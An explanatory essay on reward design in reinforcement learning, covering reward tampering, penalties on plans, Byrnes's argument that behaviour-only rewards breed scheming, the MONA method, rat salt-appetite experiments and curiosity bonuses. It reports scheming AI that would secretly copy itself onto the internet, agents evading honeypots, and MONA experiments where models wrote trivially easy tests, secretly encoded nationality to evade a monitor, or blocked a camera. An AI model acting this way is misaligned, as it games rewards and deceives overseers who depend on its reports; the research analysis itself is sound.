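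The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. If the button overwrote all feedback with a constant, the agent would learn nothing. The supervisor must also know the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term consequences. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional simulated environment, with a synthetic approval signal that met this last condition. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still performed the task well.

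In the question about $k$, the supervisor evaluates an action in a state, and the feedback changes how likely the agent is to take that action. Although the question resembles asking the agent what it might do, neither the evaluation nor the change depends on what the agent was predicting or intending when it drew $k$.

### A penalty on the plan to steal

The errand-running agent shows what rewarding a plan adds. Its reward function counts the goods it brings home and the money it has left, and subtracts 10 for any observed theft. Buying the goods earns a reward of 1, while stealing them earns 3 before any penalty because the agent keeps the money. Somebody is watching half the time.

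The agent can form three plans. The honest plan is to pay. The reckless plan is to steal without looking, which gives an average reward of $0.5 \times (3 - 10) + 0.5 \times 3 = -2$. The careful plan is to check for observers first, then pay if there are any and steal otherwise, which gives an average reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$.

| Plan | No penalties | Penalty of 10 for observed theft | Same, plus a penalty of 3 for forming a theft plan |
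|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reckless | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Careful | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The penalty for observed theft eliminates the reckless plan but not the careful one. A careful thief never incurs the penalty, so raising it from 10 to 1,000 would change nothing.

When somebody is watching, the careful thief and the honest agent both buy the goods, so a reward on behaviour gives each of them 1. Penalising the look around the shop would not reliably separate them, because honest agents look around too, and an agent with a good world model may know whether anyone is watching without looking.

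The penalty on the plan applies whenever the agent forms the plan, even on days when the agent ends up paying. If a detector recognises the plan every time, a penalty of 3 lowers the careful plan's average from 2 to −1, and any penalty above 1 makes honesty the better choice.

The plan penalty affects training through the behaviour term. Suppose the agent chooses at random between the honest and the careful plan, each with probability 0.5, and a parameter $u$ raises the probability of the careful plan through the logistic function. Without the penalty, the gradient for $u$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (2 - 1) = 0.25$, so training makes theft more likely. With the penalty, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-1 - 1) = -0.5$, so training makes theft less likely. This calculation treats the choice of plan as a random choice that training can reinforce. If the algorithm also followed the slope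 of the detector's score, the direct term would change the activations that the detector reads, without necessarily changing the plan.

An agent can collect a bonus for forming a plan without ever acting on it, but if the plan is penalized instead and detection is perfect, the agent can avoid the penalty only by not forming the plan.

The penalty for forming a plan to steal has to apply only to the plan that the agent selects. A planner compares many sequences of actions and rejects most of them, and an honest agent may have to imagine a theft to lock a door against thieves. If the penalty applied to every imagined theft, an agent that considered stealing and decided against it would earn $1 - 3 = -2$, so it would learn not to think about theft at all.

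### Punishing theft and punishing getting caught

Byrnes's 2025 post on "behaviorist" rewards makes a general argument from cases like the careful thief. A designer who punishes lying and stealing can punish only the instances that somebody notices, so the learner can't distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught.

Byrnes argues that an agent can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it. Nobody can catch every violation, especially in borderline cases, so "don't steal" predicts the agent's rewards less well than "don't steal unless you can get away with it". Learning adjusts the agent's values until they predict reward well, so Byrnes expects the agent to end up with the second rule. He expects that rule to generalise into scheming, in which an AI pretends to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to misbehave. His main example is an AI in a laboratory that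 would secretly copy itself onto the internet if it were sure it wouldn't get caught.

The theft example shows why Byrnes sets the standard at catching everything. If somebody is watching nine times out of ten, the careful plan still averages $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$. If somebody is watching 99 times out of 100, it averages 1.02. The advantage shrinks with more watching, but it disappears only when somebody is always watching.

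One response is to set honeypots, which are opportunities that look safe to the agent but are being watched. Byrnes doubts that they would remove the motive. An agent that falls for one learns that this opportunity was unsafe, and gets better at telling safe opportunities from unsafe ones. He compares it to a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot left the gates open and the guards gone, nobody would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a way to check whether training has worked.

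He also answers an objection from simplicity, that training may favour the shorter rule "follow the rules" over the one with an exception.

Byrnes concludes that such reward functions are "all doomed to eventually lead to" scheming AI. His basic argument is that scheming would be an effective way to get reward. He concedes that this argument is not airtight, because reinforcement learning does not always find the policy with the highest score. He is writing about future agents that learn and plan somewhat as a brain does. He thinks the argument would also apply to language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement learning, but he believed this was not yet true when he wrote.

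The theft example supports the weaker part of the argument, that when observed behaviour is penalised, a careful violation can still be the plan with the highest reward. It doesn't show whether an agent trained on small thefts would come to want large ones.

### Judging the step without reading the plan

A designer could weaken the careful plan, without reading it, by stopping later rewards from counting towards earlier steps. Looking around the shop earns nothing in itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces it because a profitable theft sometimes follows.

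Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training considers only the reward for the current step, as if $\gamma$ were 0. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the step seems likely to be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

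Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. In the five-square game, a purely myopic agent on square 2 would take the coin, because moving right earns no immediate reward. An overseer who recognizes that the chest is worth the walk gives "right" an approval of 8.1, so the agent goes right.

The overseer must base approval on a forecast of an action's results rather than its actual results. Farquhar and colleagues show that if approval depends on the actual results, the agent can again learn to cheat over several steps.

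In the theft example, the overseer sees no use in checking for observers and gives it no approval. Training therefore doesn't reinforce the check, and even a small penalty for looking would discourage it. An agent that doesn't know whether anyone is watching expects −2 from stealing and 1 from paying, so it pays. MONA thus produces honest behavior here with only the ordinary penalty for observed theft. But if the agent already knows that it is alone, stealing earns 3 in a single step, and MONA does not prevent a single bad action that earns a high reward.

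Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA it scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality. Ordinary training taught it to encode the applicant's nationality secretly in the notes and use it in the decision. MONA did not.
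- In a grid world, an agent earned reward for delivering a block in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and score twice, and MONA taught it to score once, as intended.

The researchers designed all three settings to make this sort of cheating possible, and the first two had only two steps each. The results show that the mechanism works where the cheating needs an early step to set up a later one.

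The overseer in MONA scores each action using its own plans, not the agent's. Two agents that take the same step for different reasons receive the same approval, so this is still a reward on behaviour. MONA allows the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it, but the agent's stated plan may not be the one it is following, and the paper warns that these explanations can make single-step cheating more likely. The paper also proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results.

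Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would limit what an agent can do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this kind. They mention move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because a MONA agent avoids strategies that its overseers can't understand, it misses brilliant ones as well as harmful ones. The researchers do not recommend the method for present-day systems.

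### The objections under Byrnes's post

Rohin Shah, senior author on the MONA paper, objected in the comments that even ordinary training rewards an agent only for what it did over a limited time. Secretly gathering power should therefore become attractive only if it increases the agent's reward within that time, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that this may hold for existing methods, but that the brain-like agents he has in mind could plan further ahead than the length of their training episodes. People can judge a plan by consequences decades away, he argued, and his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan.

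Shah and Byrnes are talking about different kinds of agent. Shah's point is sound for an agent whose values reflect only the returns it has experienced. Byrnes's argument requires an agent that learns what is good from short episodes and then applies this to imagined outcomes far in the future. A planner with a world model could do this in principle, but Byrnes's son is an example of a human doing it, which isn't evidence that a particular training method would produce an agent that does.

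Shah also thought that Byrnes demanded too much of overseers. Byrnes had argued that AI assistants would miss some misconduct. Shah answered that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them. He complained that Byrnes assumed the hostile AI would have perfect abilities while the helpful AIs would have flawed ones.

The theft example can put numbers on this. Suppose the careful thief fails to notice an observer with probability $e$, and steals in front of them. If somebody is watching a fraction $w$ of the time, its average reward becomes

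$$w\,\big[(1 - e) \times 1 + e \times (3 - 10)\big] + (1 - w) \times 3 = 3 - 2w - 8ew$$

This is better than honesty only if $e$ is below $(1 - w)/4w$. If somebody is watching half the time, the thief must miss fewer than one observer in four for stealing to be better. The limit falls to one in 36 when somebody is watching 90 percent of the time, and to about one in 400 at 99 percent. Imperfect oversight can therefore make honesty the best policy for a thief who is also imperfect, as Shah said. But under the same formula, reducing $e$ increases the agent's expected reward, so training also pushes it to become better at spotting observers, as Byrnes said about honeypots.

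Byrnes replied that he was arguing only that an AI would want to escape if it were confident, not that it would ever be confident enough to try. He compared it to a small child who enjoys climbing hills and says he would like to climb the world's highest mountain. It is easy to prevent the child from making the climb but hard to stop him from wanting to. In the example, an agent that always pays because it can't rule out an observer may still correctly estimate that stealing unseen is worth 3.

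Byrnes had also argued that the assistants would themselves be scheming. Shah pointed out that one could start with a human overseer who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy generation of AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes agreed that this answered his argument and revised the post, though he doubts the approach for other reasons.

Another commenter applied the same argument to rewards on thoughts. If the thought detector is imperfect, the real rule is again "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and getting away with it now includes faking the internal signs of sincerity. In the theft example, if the detector catches the plan only one time in four, the penalty of 3 averages 0.75, so careful theft is worth 1.25, again more than honesty. The commenter still thought such rewards would be an improvement.

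Byrnes partly agreed. He said his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards on thoughts, such as rewards for curiosity, and he hoped to work out whether and how it fails for others. His post shows a problem with rewards on behaviour but does not show that rewards on thoughts would solve it.

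## Reward for thoughts in animal brains

Byrnes is hopeful about rewards on thoughts because he believes human and animal brains already use them. He first argued from an experiment on twelve rats, and later extended the argument to how people care about each other.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to dislike a metal lever. Whenever the lever came out of the cage wall, accompanied by a sound, a tube implanted in the rat's mouth delivered water three times as salty as the sea. This happened whatever the rat did. A second lever was paired with sugar water, and a third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

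One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the researchers showed them the levers again without delivering any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more interested in levers in general.

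Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, more than 80 percent of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats normally do when something tastes good. None of the rats had yet tasted the salt in their new condition. When the researchers delivered it later that day, these reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half.

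Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The lever and the salt shortage together raised Fos by 1,700 percent in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and by over 450 percent in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. The rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, over 333 percent, was not statistically significant. The shortage alone had smaller effects in fewer regions.

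Fos shows that neurons were active but not whether they were signalling a reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) has more direct evidence, though for the taste of salt rather than a cue. In normal rats, a salty solution lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below its usual level. After sodium depletion, the solution produced peaks of activity larger than those the researchers had seen for sugar.

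The change of preference also occurs without levers. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. With no liquid in either compartment, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt solution, and normal rats preferred the other. When the researchers switched which group was sodium-deprived, the preferences switched too.

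### When rats have to taste first

Rats do not always work out what their bodies need. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes contrasts the salt result with a classic experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain no longer delivering anything. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although only the sugar water would have quenched their thirst.

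Other rats had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty before training, without any lever or chain. In the test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had apparently learned that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*.

It can be hard to tell whether an animal has already had the necessary experience. Another laboratory failed to reproduce the result, and its thirsty rats preferred the lever at once. Dickinson and Balleine noticed that this laboratory had used weaker sugar water, and they got the same outcome when they used it too. They thought this was because the weaker sugar water tasted much like plain water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty.

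An explanation of the salt experiment therefore has to account for both results. The thirsty rats did not go for the lever, as they should have if rats could always calculate what an outcome would be worth to them in a new bodily state. But the salt-deprived rats did leave the far wall, where they should have stayed if rats always had to taste the outcome in that state first.

### Paying a rat for imagining salt

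In his 2020 post, Byrnes divided the rat's brain into a learning part, which he called the neocortex, and a part that sends it rewards, which he called the subcortex. He proposed that the subcortex has an inborn rule to send a reward if the neocortex is imagining the taste of salt and the body is short of salt. When the lever appears, it reminds the rat of salt, and the rat receives a reward for the thought.

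For this to work, the subcortex has to recognise the thought. That is difficult because the neocortex learns its own representation of the world, so the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will encode salt. Byrnes considered three mechanisms and preferred a small learning system, probably in the amygdala, that reads a random set of neurons in the neocortex. This system is in effect a detector on activations. It uses signals from the rat's taste buds as training labels to learn which patterns of activity come just before salt reaches the tongue. The same patterns occur when the rat remembers or imagines salt, so the system responds then too.

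He was sceptical of another design, in which the neocortex is rewarded for sending a "salt" signal whenever it tastes salt. He saw nothing to stop the neocortex from learning to send the signal whenever the body was short of salt, whether or not it was thinking about salt.

Commenters objected that if the idea of tasting salt were rewarding in itself, a salt-deprived rat could sit still, imagine salt all day and never look for any. Byrnes accepted this and corrected the post, proposing instead that the reward follows the *change* in how strongly the neocortex expects salt. The rat would get some reward for having the idea and more as the idea became a definite plan, but it would lose reward if it dropped the idea.

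Machine learning has a standard method of this form, potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

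Let $\Phi$ be the rat's expectation of salt, from 0 to 1, and let $\gamma = 1$. The rat gets a reward of $1 - 0 = 1$ when the expectation rises from 0 to 1, no reward while it stays at 1, and a reward of $0 - 1 = -1$ when it falls back to 0. The rewards for the daydream sum to 0, however often the rat repeats it.

When the discount factor is below 1, the rewards for the rise and fall cancel only if the formula includes $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the rise is 0.9. The reward for a fall one step later is −1, which discounting reduces to −0.9, so the total is zero. If the reward were the plain change, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the rat would get 1 for the rise and a discounted −0.9 for the fall. The daydream would then give it a net reward of 0.1, and a longer daydream would give it more. Byrnes wrote only that the reward is "related to the time-derivative" of the expectation, so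 it is unclear which version he meant.

Over $T$ steps, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end, the bonuses total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the rat does in between, so they can't change which policy is best.

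By the same calculation, the bonuses from step $t$ on add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ in the behaviour term of the policy gradient. The rat's expectation at step $t$ is settled before it acts, so on average the bonuses contribute nothing to this term. They can speed up learning by signalling sooner that reward is coming, but they can't make the rat want anything that the ordinary reward doesn't already favour. Salt-deprived rats enjoy salt, so in this case the ordinary reward and the bonus favour the same behaviour.

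If a training algorithm also followed the direct term, it would lower the agent's initial expectation, because the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. An agent that starts with a lower expectation can gain more reward as that expectation rises.

Byrnes later decided that this account was probably right in other contexts but wrong for these rats, because nibbling the lever had never done anything. In a review of his own post, he suggested that when an animal suddenly expects something good, its brainstem encourages whatever the animal is thinking about. The rat is thinking about the lever, which has just appeared, so it nibbles the lever.

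### Explanations that don't reward thoughts

Gleave's planner, which can query the true reward function, would calculate that strong salt water is valuable to a salt-deprived rat, even if the rat had never been salt-deprived before. However, a rat using this planner would have no obvious reason to nibble a lever that does nothing, and the planner should also have predicted that sugar water is good for thirst.

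*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes a possible answer to the second problem, from Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. They suggest that the rat's planner correctly predicts the new value of the sugar water, but with uncertainty, because the bodily state is unfamiliar. The rat's habits don't involve this uncertainty, so they control its behaviour until it tastes the drink. Predicting what follows a cue may be less uncertain than predicting the result of an action, which could explain why the salt-deprived rats didn't have to taste first.

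A model-free learner stores only how good or bad things were after the cue. For the salt lever, that value was negative, and nothing had changed it by the time of the test. In Dayan and Berridge's own account, the rats must also have remembered that the lever meant *salt*, or they could not have changed their response to that lever alone. Dayan and Berridge therefore call the process model-based, in the limited sense that the cue predicts what is coming as well as its value. They propose that the brain then judges the predicted taste according to the body's present condition.

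They admit that nobody had yet turned this into a complete algorithm. The nearest thing was a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. It adjusts the reward $r_t$ that the animal has learned to associate with a cue by a factor $\kappa$ (kappa), which represents the current state of the body and brain. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the cue's motivating value is

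$$\tilde{V}(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Suppose the learned reward is −2 and nothing else follows. In a normal state $\kappa$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue is worth −2. If salt appetite raises $\kappa$ to 50, the logarithm is about 3.9 and the cue is worth about 1.9, so it becomes attractive without any new learning. But the formula does not explain how the brain applies the larger $\kappa$ to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever. Dayan and Berridge say that it describes the result without explaining the mechanism.

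They also mention a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex could still adjust what they had learned when they developed a new salt appetite. The adjustment therefore need not involve elaborate imagination. This result fits poorly with Byrnes's original wording but does not refute him, because he used "neocortex" as shorthand for a larger system that included the hippocampus and parts of the basal ganglia.

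A further possibility is that the reward depends on the body. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory developed by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. If $D(H)$ measures how far the body's condition $H$ is from the ideal, the reward is

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 3. A rat at 10 goes to 13, so its distance from the ideal rises from 0 to 3 and its reward is −3. A rat at 4 goes to 7, so its distance falls from 6 to 3 and its reward is +3. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses this kind of drive function to model how taste and bodily need combine in sodium appetite.

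Sodium levels, like hunger and thirst, are not thoughts, so this is an ordinary reward. It explains why the salt tasted good after the injections. To explain why the rats approached the lever before tasting any salt, the theory also needs the lever to trigger a prediction of salt, as in Dayan and Berridge's account.

Byrnes himself has raised a more mundane possibility. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and some of their food may have been slightly salty. They could then have learned that salt is good when they lacked it, and generalised from mild cases to an extreme one. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking.

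### Byrnes's later account

Byrnes now recommends his 2024 post in place of the deprecated one. In it he distinguishes two kinds of prediction that the brain learns to make from its thoughts. The first is an overall estimate of how well things are going, which corresponds to the value function in reinforcement learning. The second kind is specific to the body, such as "I am about to taste salt", and he thinks there are hundreds of these. They prepare the body for what is predicted, for example by triggering salivation.

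According to Byrnes, the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions and apply inborn rules to them. The salt lever produced the same prediction of salt before and after the injections. That prediction led to no attraction in a normal body, but in a salt-deprived body the inborn rule turned it into a signal that the current thought was good.

The thirsty rats also had an inborn rule for thirst, but Byrnes thinks the relevant prediction never reached it. He suggests that bodily predictions fade quickly if there is any delay or distraction before the outcome, whereas the general value estimate extends much further ahead in time. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap before they could drink the sugar water.

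Some evidence for this comes from rats that had learned to get food while hungry. Balleine reported in 1992 that when these rats were full, they kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap. Their lack of hunger affected the action closest to the food, but not the earlier one, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. A more systematic study in 1995 found the same pattern. Tasting slightly affected actions with almost immediate consequences and had a larger effect on actions with more distant ones.

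An apparent counterexample comes from a 1983 experiment in which salt-depleted rats pressed a lever more without tasting any salt, although in training they had had to walk to where they drank. The experimenters had trained one group with a lever that opened a door to salt water. The other group's lever opened a door to plain water, and the door to the salt water opened by itself. In the test, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes concludes that the cage as a whole reminded the rats of salt and made them eager to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to press.

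The 2024 account fits all these results, but Byrnes constructed it after they were known, and he admits that such experiments are hard to interpret. For instance, salt and sugar water might produce different predictions whatever the delay. If he is right, the rat's reward depends partly on a detector that responds to its thoughts, which makes it a reward on thoughts. The experimenters observed only that a cue for something disgusting became attractive once the rat's body needed it.

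### Whether imagining salt taught the rats anything

A reward should change what an animal does later, not just what attracts it at the moment. Two of Robinson and Berridge's results are relevant to whether imagined salt has this effect, although they did not set out to test it.

On the test day, the rats approached the salt lever as eagerly on its later appearances as on the first, and sometimes more eagerly, even though no salt had followed. We would expect this if each thought of salt rewarded the approach, but equally if the brain judged the lever afresh each time and learned nothing.

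Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats saw the lever again. It still attracted them, but much less than before. If imagined salt had acted as a reward, it could have caused this remaining attraction. But by then the rats had also tasted the real salt water while deprived, and liked it, which would have had the same effect. A better test would use rats that had seen the lever while salt-deprived but had tasted no salt until after the recovery test.

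People are easier to study than other animals because they can imagine things on request. Dayan and Berridge cite a 2013 study by Barron, Dolan and Behrens in which people assigned value to foods they had only imagined, though judging an imagined food is different from learning from it.

Byrnes writes in the review of his 2020 post that he cannot salivate just by deciding to, but that vividly imagining a salty cracker works a little. He thinks this trick tends to wear out, because each time he salivates and then eats nothing salty, the system that controls salivation gets a signal that its prediction was wrong. Correcting a predictor this way makes it hard to trigger with daydreams. The problem is that it would also soon stop responding to thoughts about real people who are somewhere else.

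### Caring about people who are not there

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), which collects his ideas about why people aren't ruthless, Byrnes argues that people can receive a reward just by thinking. For example, someone who puzzles over a remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing has happened except a thought.

Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why evolution might have produced such a system. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view and make the sight of it unpleasant, but they can't build one for the belief that an unseen spider is in the room, because every brain represents that belief differently. If the reward function responded only to spiders in view, the animal would at first avoid unseen spiders too, because the two situations are similar. But it would get no negative reward while the spider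 was out of sight, so he expects it would learn the difference and feel better as soon as it closed its eyes.

In his solution, the brain generalises *before* it issues the reward. When spiders are in view, a predictor learns which thoughts accompany them. It then triggers a real negative reward when the same thoughts occur with no spider in view. The animal keeps treating hidden spiders as bad because they still lead to negative reward.

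The example overstates the difficulty for ordinary reinforcement learning. Hidden spiders sometimes reappear, so a value function would learn to assign a lower value to states where a spider is hidden. An animal without the extra predictor would still fear a hidden spider to the extent that it expected to meet it again. The argument is stronger when the absent thing will never affect the agent.

Byrnes applies the idea to compassion. In his account, inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch respond when another person is present. While these detectors are active, a predictor learns which thoughts go with other people and their feelings. When nobody is present, the predictor stops learning but still responds to thoughts. Thinking about an absent friend in pain is therefore unpleasant, and the predictor doesn't learn from the friend's absence to stop responding to that thought.

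The theft example shows why the pause in learning would matter. Suppose the errand-running agent knows it is alone in the shop, so stealing earns a reward of 3 and paying earns 1. If a predictor attaches a penalty of 3 to the thought of the shopkeeper's loss, stealing is worth 0 and the agent pays. If the predictor kept learning while the shopkeeper was away, each thought of the loss would count as a false alarm and shrink the penalty by, say, a tenth. After four such thoughts, the penalty would be $3 \times 0.9^4 \approx 1.97$, stealing would be worth 1.03, and the agent would steal.

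Byrnes supports his account with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that will put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that no signal could ever pass between them. In return, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses the button. Omega returns each day with a worse offer. On day 10, Byrnes refuses to press a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

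He compares himself with the scheming AI in his argument about "behaviorist" rewards. Both could give in to temptation without anyone punishing them. The difference, he says, is that thinking about the suffering aliens feels as immediately bad to him as stubbing his toe.

Most readers will share Byrnes's reaction to the button, but that doesn't show that his proposed mechanism is right. Someone who learned from ordinary rewards and punishments that hurting others is bad could generalise to aliens and refuse too. We could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the reluctance survives many unpunished harms to people who are far away. Byrnes points out that most people don't learn to cheat their absent friends, which suggests that it does, but friends usually come back and may find out. He presents the predictor and its learning rule as a hypothesis about the brain and calls his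 account oversimplified.

Even if the account is correct, a penalty that depends on thinking about the victim has a loophole. The errand-running agent could avoid it by paying for the goods or by stealing them without thinking about the shopkeeper.

The objection about daydreaming also applies here. Byrnes believes people get a small reward from imagining that someone they admire would approve of them, and he calls the result pride. This reward is fainter than the one for actual approval but available at any time, and he wouldn't be surprised if a person sought it 10,000 times a day. In the salt story, he avoided rewarding daydreams by taking the reward back when the rat's expectation fell. His description of pride doesn't include this step, so a person can get the reward repeatedly without doing anything to earn approval.

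## Rewards for surprise, information and confidence

Machine learning papers have described some rewards on thoughts since the early 1990s, including the curiosity rewards that Byrnes named as an exception. A curious agent earns reward when its predictions are wrong, so the reward depends on what the agent expected as well as what happened. Other methods reward an agent for gaining information or for being confident in its answer.

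### Prediction error as a reward

Curiosity helps when the ordinary reward is rare. In one maze based on the video game Doom, the agent gets 1 point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and the best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. An agent that wanders at random may never find the vest and so have no reward to learn from. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) adds a second reward that the agent can earn before it reaches the vest.

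Their method uses a small world model. One network condenses each screen $s$ into a list of features, $\phi(s)$. A second network, the forward model, takes the current features and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The curiosity reward is the squared error of this prediction, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

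In the five-square game, let the only feature be the square's number, and let $\eta = 1$. If the forward model wrongly predicts that moving right from square 3 leaves the piece on square 3, the move earns $\tfrac12 (3-4)^2 = 0.5$. After training corrects the model, the same move from square 3 earns 0. A reward function that took only the square and the move as inputs could not return both values.

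The behaviour term of the policy gradient leads this agent to places it can't yet predict, as the designer intended. The direct term would make the forward model worse, because worse predictions bring more reward. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the policy to raise the prediction error and the forward model to lower it, with separate parameters for each, so the agent can get more reward only by finding something new to predict.

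They report that curiosity was crucial for finding the vest. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the ordinary reward and trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments. In three quarters of the Atari games, an agent using Pathak's features still scored more points than one acting at random. In Breakout, for example, the agent keeps hitting bricks because the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as it hits more of them. It also avoids losing its last life, because that returns it to an opening position it already knows. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

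Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because game designers place new things along the path to success. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than a random agent.

Byrnes notes in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that curiosity makes it harder to align an AI with what its designers want. The errand-running agent shows one way this could happen. If it has always paid, it can predict what happens when it pays but not what happens when it steals, so a curiosity bonus favours stealing.

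### The noisy television

Pathak and colleagues describe an agent that watches leaves moving in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will go, so its curiosity reward for watching them never runs out. The usual example of this problem is a television showing static.

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for surprise can seek out random outcomes even when its world model is perfect. If the reward is $-\log_2$ of the outcome's predicted probability, the expected reward under a perfect model is the entropy of the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so each toss earns 1, however often the agent has tossed it. Suppose the agent on square 2 also has a coin, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Tossing it forever earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, while fetching the chest earns 8.1.

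They tested this by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents with only the ordinary reward never found it. With the television, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

Pathak and colleagues had tried to prevent such traps through their choice of features. They trained the feature network to predict the agent's action from the screens before and after it. Moving leaves don't help with this prediction, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent them. But this doesn't help with a television that the agent controls, because the agent's own actions change the picture.

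*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the same year, changes what the agent predicts. A *target network* with random, fixed weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce these numbers on the observations the agent has collected, and its error is the bonus. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the agent gets no extra reward merely because the result of an action is random. Static could still attract the agent for a while, since every frame is a new image.

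One objection is that the second network might learn to copy the target perfectly, which would make the bonus zero everywhere. In a test on images of handwritten digits, ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy, and the error stayed high for digits that were rare in the training data.

The method did best on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. It averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. An agent whose bonus came from predicting the next observation averaged 400. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so at the doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next.

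Once the random-network agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive.

A direct successor, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), samples the target's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it. Its bonus uses statistics of these samples, so researchers can analyse mathematically how the bonus shrinks.

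### Paying for information instead of surprise

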